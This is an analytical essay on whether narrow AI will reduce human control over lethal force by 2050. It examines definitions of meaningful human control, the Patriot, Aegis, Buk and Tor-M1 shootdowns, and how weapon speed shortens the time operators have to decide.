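# Whether Narrow AI Will Reduce Human Control over Lethal Force by 2050

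## The 2021 forecast and the terms it uses

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since the 1970s, armed forces have used machines with some of this ability, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons more broadly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Much of that discussion is about what these weapons will be able to do and how much control people will still have over each attack.

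In March 2021, the international relations scholars Watts and Bode published a forecast titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*. They consider machines with human-like intelligence, such as the robots of film and television, unlikely by 2050, if ever. General AI, which could do most of what people can do, faces far greater technical obstacles than narrow AI, which engineers build for a specific task such as recognising vehicles in video. But they think narrow AI will probably keep advancing. As it does, they expect weapons to identify, select and attack targets faster, perform more complex tasks, and place heavier demands on their operators. Watts and Bode conclude that, over time, operators will lose still more of their control over specific decisions to use force.

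The word "still" matters because the essay accompanied a longer study of air defence systems, published a month earlier, in which the same two researchers had already judged human control over some targeting decisions to be essentially meaningless. That study, *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), found control meaningless in two ways. Operators could not deliberate, given the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on the people in charge. Control had also come to mean less over the years, as armed forces handed one task after another to machines. The forecast extends this slow decline to 2050.

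Watts and Bode forecast that control will shrink, but they do not give a probability, an amount or a threshold below which control would be gone, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply some of these details. The strength of their wording also varies. They write in one sentence that the developments "will" reduce control and in another that they "will likely" do so, and they end the essay by saying that the pressures will multiply if current trends continue.

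The forecast can be written as a chain of steps. First, narrow AI improves. Armed forces then build it into weapons and the software around them. The weapons become faster, their tasks more complex and their operators more heavily burdened. As a result, people have less control at the point of use, the moment of selecting and attacking a particular target. Watts and Bode skip the adoption step and go directly from advances in AI to faster weapons, as if every usable advance ended up in a weapon.

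Each link can fail while the others hold:

- **The advance in AI.** Progress may stall, or come in tasks of little military use. AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those their designers had in mind, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out, and they need complete and accurate data, which battlefields seldom supply.
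- **Adoption.** Armed forces may decline to buy what engineers can build, or may keep it away from the use of force.
- **The three pressures.** The same software can lighten an operator's work. Blanchard and Bruun mention programs that filter intelligence material, so that analysts need not read all of it and have more room for thought.
- **The loss of control.** Weapons may become faster and more complex while better training, larger crews or tighter limits on use make up for it.

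The forecast depends little on the premise about general AI. If general AI did arrive before 2050, human control might still shrink, but for other reasons. Humans can also lose control without AI, as with a landmine, which goes off without anyone choosing the victim.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Watts and Bode define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without direct human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that, after activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

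Whether such weapons exist yet depends on how they are defined. In 2021 Watts and Bode wrote of fully autonomous weapons "if ever developed", though their longer study allowed one possible exception, the Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target). By August 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Bode and Watts had in mind machines that move about independently, select targets and modify their own objectives, while the ICRC counts any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The British Ministry of Defence used a still stricter definition in its 2011 and 2017 doctrine, which required an autonomous system to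 understand "higher-level intent and direction". Critics whom Bode and Watts cite called that threshold futuristic, and a House of Lords committee urged the government to align its definition with those of other countries.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who then decides. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that such software can describe a situation, predict what may happen next and recommend an action. For instance, it might nominate a man as a potential target because his movements resemble those of known suspects. Armed forces can use it at almost any stage of targeting, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission.

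The difference is clearest when the machine is wrong. Suppose a program mistakes a farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher. In an autonomous weapon, that identification triggers an attack unless something prevents it. In a decision-support system, the lorry appears on a screen as a recommended target, and harm follows only if a person believes the recommendation and acts on it. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun list safeguards that include limits set beforehand on the types of target, the area and the duration, and a way to stop the weapon once it is running. For decision support, protection depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's recommendations. A user with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds little protection.

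One system can be both. The American Patriot, an air defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. Operators switch between the modes by changing a setting, subject to their orders and rules of engagement (the instructions on when and how a force may use its weapons). Human control can therefore shrink from one day to the next without any new equipment, and a forecast based only on new weapons would miss this change.

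### From deliberation to no human part

Bode and Watts describe several levels between full control and none, using a scale that Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018) judged each level in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

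| Level | Who does what | Place of the person | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | In the loop | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | In the loop | Unacceptable |
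| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it with no person involved | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

A person "in the loop" must approve each attack. A person "on the loop" can only watch an attack and stop it, and a person "out of the loop" has no part in it after activation. Bode and Watts, however, classify approval before attack (level 3) as "on the loop" because the person only reacts to a target the machine has chosen. They add that at machine speed, a required approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit.

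On paper, if the person does nothing, an attack that needs approval does not happen, while one that is subject only to a veto goes ahead. Sharkey objects to the veto partly because an attack that proceeds unless someone stops it undermines the presumptions in favour of civilians in international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives an invented case in which a drone requests approval but then treats silence as permission. The drone requests authorisation from its operators to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone has received no answer, and it fires, killing six noncombatants.

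The length of the veto period also matters more than the scale suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of the scale in which a human supervisor at the fourth level "retains the power to override" the program's choices. This version omits Sharkey's time limit, but a supervisor who has ten minutes to override a choice has a very different job from one who has four seconds.

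Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is his most contestable verdict, because a human still has to give approval at that level. His reason is that fast, automatic thinking suppresses doubt and favours the first suggestion a person receives, so someone who only approves tends not to look for contrary evidence. How strong that effect is, and whether design and training can weaken it, are empirical questions that cannot be settled by defining levels of control. Sharkey has similar doubts about level 2 when the software ranks its list of targets, since a hurried operator may simply take the one at the top.

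### What makes control meaningful

British policy prompted the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a government spokesman promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence was less reassuring. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. This is roughly Sharkey's level 3. The ministry considered it as lawful as an attack from a manned aircraft, provided the supervisor believed, on the available information, that the attack met the legal requirements. The ministry added that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could also be legal.

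Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to this gap between promise and doctrine. The British NGO argued that some human control is always present, because someone always sets a mission's parameters, so "human control" alone promises very little. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

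The campaigners deliberately left the word "meaningful" vague. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, presents the phrase as a way to express what growing autonomy in weapons puts at risk. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published the same month, say that "meaningful" mainly indicates that people still have to agree on what form of control is necessary. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, is not really in control. They say control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

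Roff and Moyes also insist that people exercise this control over each individual attack. Someone has to apply legal judgment to each one, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. Orders from a general who planned the campaign are not enough. But nobody has defined in practical terms how large an attack is. One attack may involve several targets, and the law does not specify how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. If commanders came to treat a day's operation over a whole district as a single attack, one approval would cover all of it, and human control over "individual attacks" would be only nominal. The phrase "specific decisions to use force" in the 2021 forecast could be interpreted just as broadly.

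Bode and Watts narrow the standard to what an operator needs at the moment of use, and name three conditions:

1. a functional understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses;
2. sufficient situational understanding, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next;
3. the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

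They add that operators should be able to abort an attack. These conditions link the three pressures to the loss of control. More complex systems are harder to understand, heavier demands leave operators less attention for the situation, and greater speed takes away the time they need to question the machine. One pressure can weaken more than one condition, since a complex system also takes longer to question, but each condition is still a place to look for the effect that Watts and Bode predict.

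The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in Directive 3000.09, its directive on autonomy in weapons. "Levels" implies that the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and a commander can exercise judgment well before an attack, for instance by deciding where and for how long to use a weapon. "Control over individual attacks" ties people more closely to each strike. Under the American wording, a commander who has carefully chosen the area, time and weapon may have done enough, even if nobody looks at the individual targets.

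Trabucco defends a wider view of this kind. She argues that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control (Article 36 had acknowledged this in 2013, and wanted a treaty for that reason). She also argues that combatants must already gather adequate information about an attack, so demanding it adds nothing, that accountability comes after the event and does not affect how the weapon behaves, and that requiring a human action sacrifices the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. She would look for human judgment across the weapon's whole life, from design through operational planning to the engagement itself. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out the ICRC's contrary position, that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use, and that militaries may have to design and use weapons to work at human speed. Both sides could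 accept every factual step in the 2021 forecast and still disagree about whether the result is a loss of control or a shift of control to an earlier stage.

### What one could measure

None of these definitions specifies a unit of measurement, but Sharkey's necessary conditions suggest some quantities. He asks for awareness of the target area, active engagement with the decision, enough time to deliberate and a rapid means of calling off the attack, all of which can be observed.

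Decision time is the seconds or minutes a person has to judge one target before it is too late to act or stop the attack. The information available to that person is harder to count, but Article 36's requirements can serve as a checklist for whether the operator sees why the software proposed this object and what else is in the area, or sees only a marker and a score. The number of targets per person in a given period limits the attention each can receive. These three measures can change in different directions. A new decision-support system may give an analyst more information about each target but also many more targets, and deciding whether control had grown or shrunk would then require an argument as well as measurements.

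How often people overrule the machine looks like the most direct measure, and it is the easiest to misread. The overall rate *r* depends on three other quantities:

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of the wrong ones that the operator rejects, and *f* is the share of correct ones that the operator rejects by mistake. Suppose two operators each review 100 recommendations, and *f* is zero for both. The first operator's machine makes 2 errors, and the operator catches both. The second operator's machine makes 10, and the operator catches 2. Both operators overrule the machine 2 percent of the time, but the second lets eight wrong targets through. A low overrule rate may therefore mean an excellent machine or an inattentive operator, and only someone who knows how often the machine was wrong can tell which.

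Outsiders rarely have such figures. Article 36 complained in 2013 that the British government published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement, and Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that much of what is known about existing autonomous capabilities was either classified or speculative. Bode and Watts found more substantial information about what operators did in cases where a system had shot down the wrong aircraft than they could generally find about systems in ordinary service. The best-documented evidence on human control therefore comes from its failures, and it gives much more detail about how control fails than about how often.

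## What air defence systems have shown since the 1970s

The 2021 forecast extends a decline in human control that Bode and Watts believed they had already found in air defence systems, which find and track aircraft and missiles and shoot down those that threaten a ship, a base or a city. SIPRI counts 89 states that operate such systems. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, wrote that Phalanx, an American ship's gun, and Iron Dome, an Israeli missile system, seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, that they target munitions and not people, and that an operator can override them. Bode and Watts disputed this, using a catalogue of 28 systems and five cases in which a crew shot down the wrong aircraft.

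Militaries began automating air defence because targets got faster. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, and their Mark 14 gunsight only corrected for how far the aircraft would fly before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left too little time to aim this way. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles, and navies began to look for a faster last line of defence. Phalanx first went to sea in 1980, and comparable Russian and French systems entered service around the same time.

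### From radar contact to launch

An air defence system consists of radars, a command module with computers and a small crew, launchers or guns, and the missiles or shells they fire. Bode and Watts divide its operation into three stages:

1. The radar detects an object and the system calculates its course and speed. It compares these with the zones in which it may fire, which take account of civilian and friendly flight paths. Some systems also send an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The operators consult their rules of engagement, and an assessment follows of whether the object is a threat.
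2. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by criteria that people programmed beforehand.
3. The system fires at the target, with or without a person's approval at that moment.

In manual mode an operator authorises the launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode the system detects targets and fires on them within its programmed limits, while the operator watches and can abort. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley calls Patriot's manual mode "semi-automatic". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

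Switching to manual mode gives the final decision back to a person, but it changes much less about the information that person uses. In both modes, the operator usually sees a symbol on a screen that software has already labelled as an aircraft, a cruise missile or something else. If the label is wrong, an operator in manual mode has to notice the error from speed, altitude and whatever else the system or the radio provides.

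### The catalogue of 28 systems

To find out how far automation had gone, Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, collected public information on 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, which defend a ship or base at short range, eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Watts and Bode chose systems to cover all three types, the main countries that develop autonomous weapons, and the period from the 1970s to the present. They also deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others considered harmless, and the types that had shot down airliners. Because the sample is purposive, the share of its systems with a given feature is weak evidence of how common that feature is among air defence systems in general.

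The catalogue uses two proxies for automation. The first is response time, the time a system can take from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The second is the number of targets a system can track or engage at once. Bode and Watts chose these because some data on them existed, and because armed forces had automated air defence largely to handle more targets at greater speed than people can.

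| System | Response time | Targets at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia, close-in) | 3–6 seconds | Engages up to 6 |
| MANTIS (Germany, close-in) | 4–5 seconds | No data |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia, close-in) | 4–6 seconds | Tracks up to 20, engages up to 4 |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands, close-in) | 5–6 seconds | Tracks up to 30, prioritises up to 4 |
| Crotale NG (France, close-in) | 6 seconds | Tracks up to 8 |
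| S-400 (Russia, area) | 9–10 seconds | Engages up to 36 |
| Patriot (United States, area) | No figure found | Tracks up to 100, guides up to 9 missiles |
| AK-630M (Russia, close-in) | No data | No data |

Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target, and if necessary abort the attack, in about six seconds. The question is fair, but response time measures how quickly the machine can act. The time a person has to decide also depends on how far away the radar first detects the target and how fast the target is approaching. The capacity to engage 36 targets also does not mean that a crew has ever faced that many.

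The figures are uncertain because they come from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and online databases. The response time for the Kashtan-M close-in weapon, for example, comes from its manufacturer, which has an incentive to advertise a short one. Companies and ministries also seldom publish failed tests. Bode and Watts acknowledge these problems and call their entries indicative.

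Another difficulty is that armed forces may have an automatic mode and not use it. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise every release of weapons in British operations, even by Phalanx. By contrast, the German MANTIS, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, can work without human involvement once its operators have assessed the situation and decided to activate it, though they can still shut it down. Rules of engagement determine which of these arrangements applies on a given day, and armed forces generally keep those rules secret.

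### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and weapons from detection to interception. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, sent warnings on channels that the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring, and fired at 10:51.

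Part of the confusion came from a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis numbers each object it follows, and it first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131. The number 4474 passed to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up 4474 would have found a descending aircraft. Captain Rogers, who commanded the *Vincennes*, did not know about the change. His crew told him that the approaching aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and the system displayed it as climbing, but senior personnel did not check.

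The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". The system could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to judge it. The investigators pointed to combat stress as a probable and significant cause, and to the very short time the captain had to decide. Bode and Watts put more weight on the difficulty of working with such a complex system, which some senior staff in the ship's combat information centre were reportedly uncomfortable using.

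A nearby frigate without Aegis, USS *Sides*, received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the *Vincennes* launched its missiles.

This comparison shows that a crew could read the available data correctly, but it cannot isolate the effect of Aegis because the ships differed in other ways. The *Vincennes* was in the middle of a surface battle, its crew believed that the aircraft was coming straight at them, and no cruiser with Aegis had been in combat before. The captain's temperament may also have affected the outcome.

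### The airliners of 2014 and 2020

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defence system, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. International investigators concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory controlled by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denied involvement.

A Buk battery normally includes a vehicle with a large radar, a command vehicle and one or more launch vehicles. The evidence suggests that the launcher that shot down Flight MH17 was operating alone. Its crew would have had no connection to civilian air traffic data and would have known little about the target beyond its height and movement. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had come down over the region in the previous four weeks of fighting with separatists, yet Ukraine had kept the airspace open and nearly all airlines went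 on using it. Nobody has established publicly whether the Buk was in manual or automatic mode, so we can learn little about automation from the case. It does show the danger of a crew having a powerful weapon while knowing very little about what is in the sky around them.

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Russian-made Tor-M1 at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the air defence network had warned its units several times of approaching cruise missiles, and that the operator had mistaken the airliner for one. The operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic.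 Because the Tor-M1's radar has a short range, he had about ten seconds to interpret the data.

The airliner's speed, altitude and civilian flight path should all have counted against an attack. But the unit seems to have lacked a full picture of Iranian air traffic, as is usual for a short-range system mounted on a vehicle. Bode and Watts, writing before the final investigation reports of 2021, relied on Iranian statements and outside experts. They say it is unclear which mode the crew used, but manual is more likely because in automatic mode the software would probably not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile, which flies very differently. If this is right, the crew made a mistake that automatic mode would have avoided.

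Even so, the Tor-M1 operator had little control. In manual mode the attack needed his approval, but he had hardly any time to deliberate and little information to go on. The case therefore supports the claim that a person "in the loop" may have very little control, but not the claim that automatic firing was to blame.

### Patriot in 2003

The two cases from the invasion of Iraq are more informative about automation, partly because Hawley, who had worked on Patriot, later described how it came to be used as it was. He reported that an engineer at the main contractor told him Patriot's automatic mode had inherited its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept the opening salvo of ballistic missiles in a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran the engagement. Patriot works lower down, where the sky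 is crowded and targets are easier to misidentify.

Studies that Hawley took part in before 1984 found Patriot's software too "brittle" for automatic use against ordinary aircraft, by which he means that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Crews were therefore first instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scuds, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. Patriot's performance impressed the army. Hawley's 1992 paper warning against automatic mode had no effect, and between the 1991 and 2003 wars the army reduced Patriot crews' experience and training.

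In late March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew got no reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class covered many such missiles from around the world and could have been narrowed to fit the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also listed the serviceability of the Tornado's IFF equipment among the factors, so a fault there may have contributed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whose book Bode and Watts cite, writes that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

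The accounts differ somewhat on how automatic this engagement was. Bode and Watts write that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, but the British inquiry describes a crew that decided to fire and then launched the missile.

The automatic mode clearly mattered in the next case, on 2 April. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone brought a launcher back to "ready". Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant that crews should prepare, but he either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode.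 The first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F-18, killing its pilot. The two incidents killed three people, including the Tornado's crew of two.

The standby rule was an attempt to restore human control by adding a human step to an automatic process. It failed because the person who took that step misunderstood what it would do. A functional understanding of the system, which is Bode and Watts's first condition for meaningful control, would have prevented the launch even without extra time.

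An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought both crews had done what the army had trained them to do. He has an interest in this account, since the accidents bore out his warnings, but the army had similar concerns. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Major General Michael Vane, then the chief of air defence artillery, complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" when he asked the Army Research Laboratory to review the accidents in 2004. In an email that colleagues forwarded to Hawley, Vane had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

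### What armed forces changed afterwards

After the Iran Air disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research that included human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It then redesigned the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. According to the first investigation, the system had worked as designed, but the redesign suggests that the navy came to see the design itself as a source of mistakes, along with the crew's fear.

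Bode and Watts say that specialists continue to doubt whether even the best crew could cope with so much data under stress. Their source is a *Newsweek* article from December 1992, four years after the disaster, when a seven-year programme that followed it could not yet have ended, so the article is not evidence of how well the new displays worked. Decades without another disaster like Iran Air would be weak evidence that they helped, because few Aegis crews have had to make the same kind of decision.

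The main change for Patriot after 2003 was a rule that crews needed specific authorisation before engaging. It had to come from the air force authority that controls the airspace and so has a better idea of which friendly aircraft are in it. The rule increased human control, but an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to ask anyone, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", as Hawley put it in a phrase quoted by Bode and Watts. Training grew slightly longer but changed little in substance. Army researchers set up a series of training tests meant to improve human control over the system, but the army did not carry them out as planned and they led to no significant changes.

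Of the two reforms, better displays may give a person more control in the same number of seconds. Outside authorisation also increases control, but it takes time, so it will be possible less often if weapons become as fast as the 2021 forecast predicts.

### How much five failures can prove

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has, in some situations, become essentially meaningless. Their examples make this plausible, even though they chose them because something had gone wrong. One crew with no real chance to question its machine would be enough to support the conclusion, even if that crew had a good record elsewhere. But the selection is a serious weakness in judging how common such situations are, because the sample could not include engagements in which a crew correctly identified an enemy missile or correctly held fire.

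Patriot's use in 2003 is the only case that allows even a rough error rate. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the estimate is very uncertain. If they are treated as a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The 18 percent figure also leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot crews tracked and did not attack.

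Even a count of successes would need careful interpretation. According to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in the first Gulf War and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share below 9 percent. The figures differed partly because the army counted an interception whenever a Patriot missile exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed. A successful interception also doesn't show whether a human was in control. If a machine selects the right target and the operator approves it without looking, the outcome is good, but the operator has no more real control than in the Tornado case. The missing successes could therefore include many more examples of what Bode and Watts describe, as well as many counterexamples.

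The sample also leaves out people who held fire when they should not have. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi fighter for about an hour, and the captain decided not to engage. The fighter hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Bode and Watts mention the attack only as background to the Iran Air case. The attack led the United States to loosen its rules of engagement in the Gulf, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told Congress that a captain who genuinely believed he was under threat was expected to act aggressively. Captain Rogers fired on the Iran Air flight fourteen months after the *Stark* was hit. With the old rules and the same Aegis displays, he might have waited.

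People under pressure also make mistakes when no automatic mode is in use. The catalogue records that in 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The ship's Phalanx gun had locked on to the aircraft but was under manual control, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early. Bode and Watts also liken their cases to Korean Air Lines Flight 007, an airliner that a Soviet fighter pilot shot down in 1983 with no automated missile battery involved.

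Of the five main cases, only the F-18 clearly involved a weapon that fired because it was in automatic mode. Captain Rogers decided to fire on Iran Air 655. The Tor-M1 operator probably also decided to fire in 2020, but outsiders don't know whether the Buk operator did. Bode and Watts consider the loss of control most acute when the person is "on the loop" and the machine fires unless someone stops it, but their cases provide the least evidence about this arrangement. They provide better evidence about people who decide for themselves whether to fire, based on what a machine shows them, so they are relevant to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

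Ding (2024) offers a rival to explanations that focus on the crew, arguing in *Machine Failing* that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to military accidents. His four cases include the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker. The navy at first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The navy's own review described a tendency to add automation without considering how it would affect operators trained on older equipment.

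This reading fits the changed track number and the overly broad missile criteria at least as well as the argument from automation does, and it leads to a more hopeful forecast. If poor development is the main cause, armed forces could add automation and lose less control by involving operators earlier and testing more. If the cause is the division of labour itself, with a machine doing nearly everything and a person waiting to catch its mistakes, better software will help only up to a point. The evidence from 2003 fits both explanations, since the Patriot crews received bad classifications and also trusted the system too much.

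### The trend since the 1970s

The forecast depends on human control declining over time, and the catalogue is better suited to showing examples of weak control than a decline. It generally gives one response time for each system, with no earlier values. Goalkeeper, whose prototype the Dutch navy tested in 1979, takes five to six seconds to respond. MANTIS, which the German air force received in 2012, takes four to five, and a recent naval version of Pantsir takes three to five. If the Goalkeeper figure also holds for its original version, the response times of close-in systems fell by only a second or two in three decades, and human operators had already lost most of their time to act before the period began.

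Upgrades give some evidence of a continuing shift. New algorithms helped Goalkeeper detect targets and switch between them faster. Russian media reported in 2018 that the armed forces had tested an automated control system with elements of AI for Pantsir and S-400 batteries, which would let the batteries respond without analysis at command posts. If the reports are accurate, this is close to what the forecast predicts, since software takes over a step that people used to perform. But other upgrades gave operators more information. A thermal camera on Crotale lets them see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The 1999 version of Phalanx added stations where operators can track and identify targets by eye before firing, to help deal with small boats and slow aircraft.

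Human control over Patriot also rose and fell with orders, training and the kind of target, while the system became more capable throughout. Its first instructions in the 1980s discouraged automatic mode, the army embraced it in 1991, and after 2003 crews had to ask for outside permission. Bode and Watts describe a gradual process in which each software update left operators with a smaller but harder role. This account fits Patriot well up to 2003 but less well afterwards. They also claim that such practice has made a reduced human role seem appropriate to states, but that is a claim about norms and would need other evidence.

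The clearest change is in the targets that air defence crews face, which once were aircraft and now also include ballistic missiles, rockets and drones. *Patriot*, a profile of the missile system by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists 18 countries that operate it and includes loitering munitions among the targets that newer versions can engage. Against ballistic missiles, however, Safeguard was nearly autonomous from the start because no crew could have done the job by hand, so there was no earlier period of careful human deliberation to lose. Automation has since spread to more countries and more kinds of engagement. This alone can reduce the share of decisions that people control, even if no crew has less control over the same kind of target than its predecessors had.

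## How speed shortens the time for a human decision

The response time of an air defence system is only one of the things that determine how long a person has to judge a target. For one incoming missile the calculation is short:

*T* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *R*

The operator has *T* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *R* seconds to decide, where *D* is the distance at which the defender detects the missile, *d* the distance at which firing must begin, *v* the missile's speed and *R* the system's response time. The missile takes (*D* − *d*) / *v* seconds to fly from *D* to *d*, and the system's response takes up *R* of those seconds.

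In an illustrative case, a missile skims the sea towards a ship, which detects it at 27.6 km. The curve of the earth sets that limit, which is about how far a radar 20 metres above the water can detect an object 5 metres above the water. The ship must begin firing when the missile is 5 km away, and its system needs 6 seconds before then. At 306 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, the missile covers the 22.6 km in between in 74 seconds, which leaves the operator about 68 seconds to decide. At 1,020 metres per second, three times the speed of sound, it takes 22 seconds and the operator has about 16.

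The operator has to use some of the 16 seconds to notice the track, read the data, perhaps ask someone, and press a button, which leaves less time for thinking. The example also overstates the time available against the fast missile, because a defender must fire when a faster missile is farther away to hit it at the same distance from the ship. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, a firing distance of 5 km against the slow missile corresponds to 7.7 km against the fast one, and the decision time falls from 16 seconds to about 13. The Iranian operator who shot down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had about ten seconds.

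The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the firing distance at 5 km. All its figures are illustrative.

| Change | Decision time at 306 m/s | Decision time at 1,020 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Software halves the response time to 3 seconds | 71 seconds | 19 seconds |
| An aircraft's radar detects the missile at 60 km | 174 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Jamming or a stealthy shape delays detection to 15 km | 27 seconds | 4 seconds |

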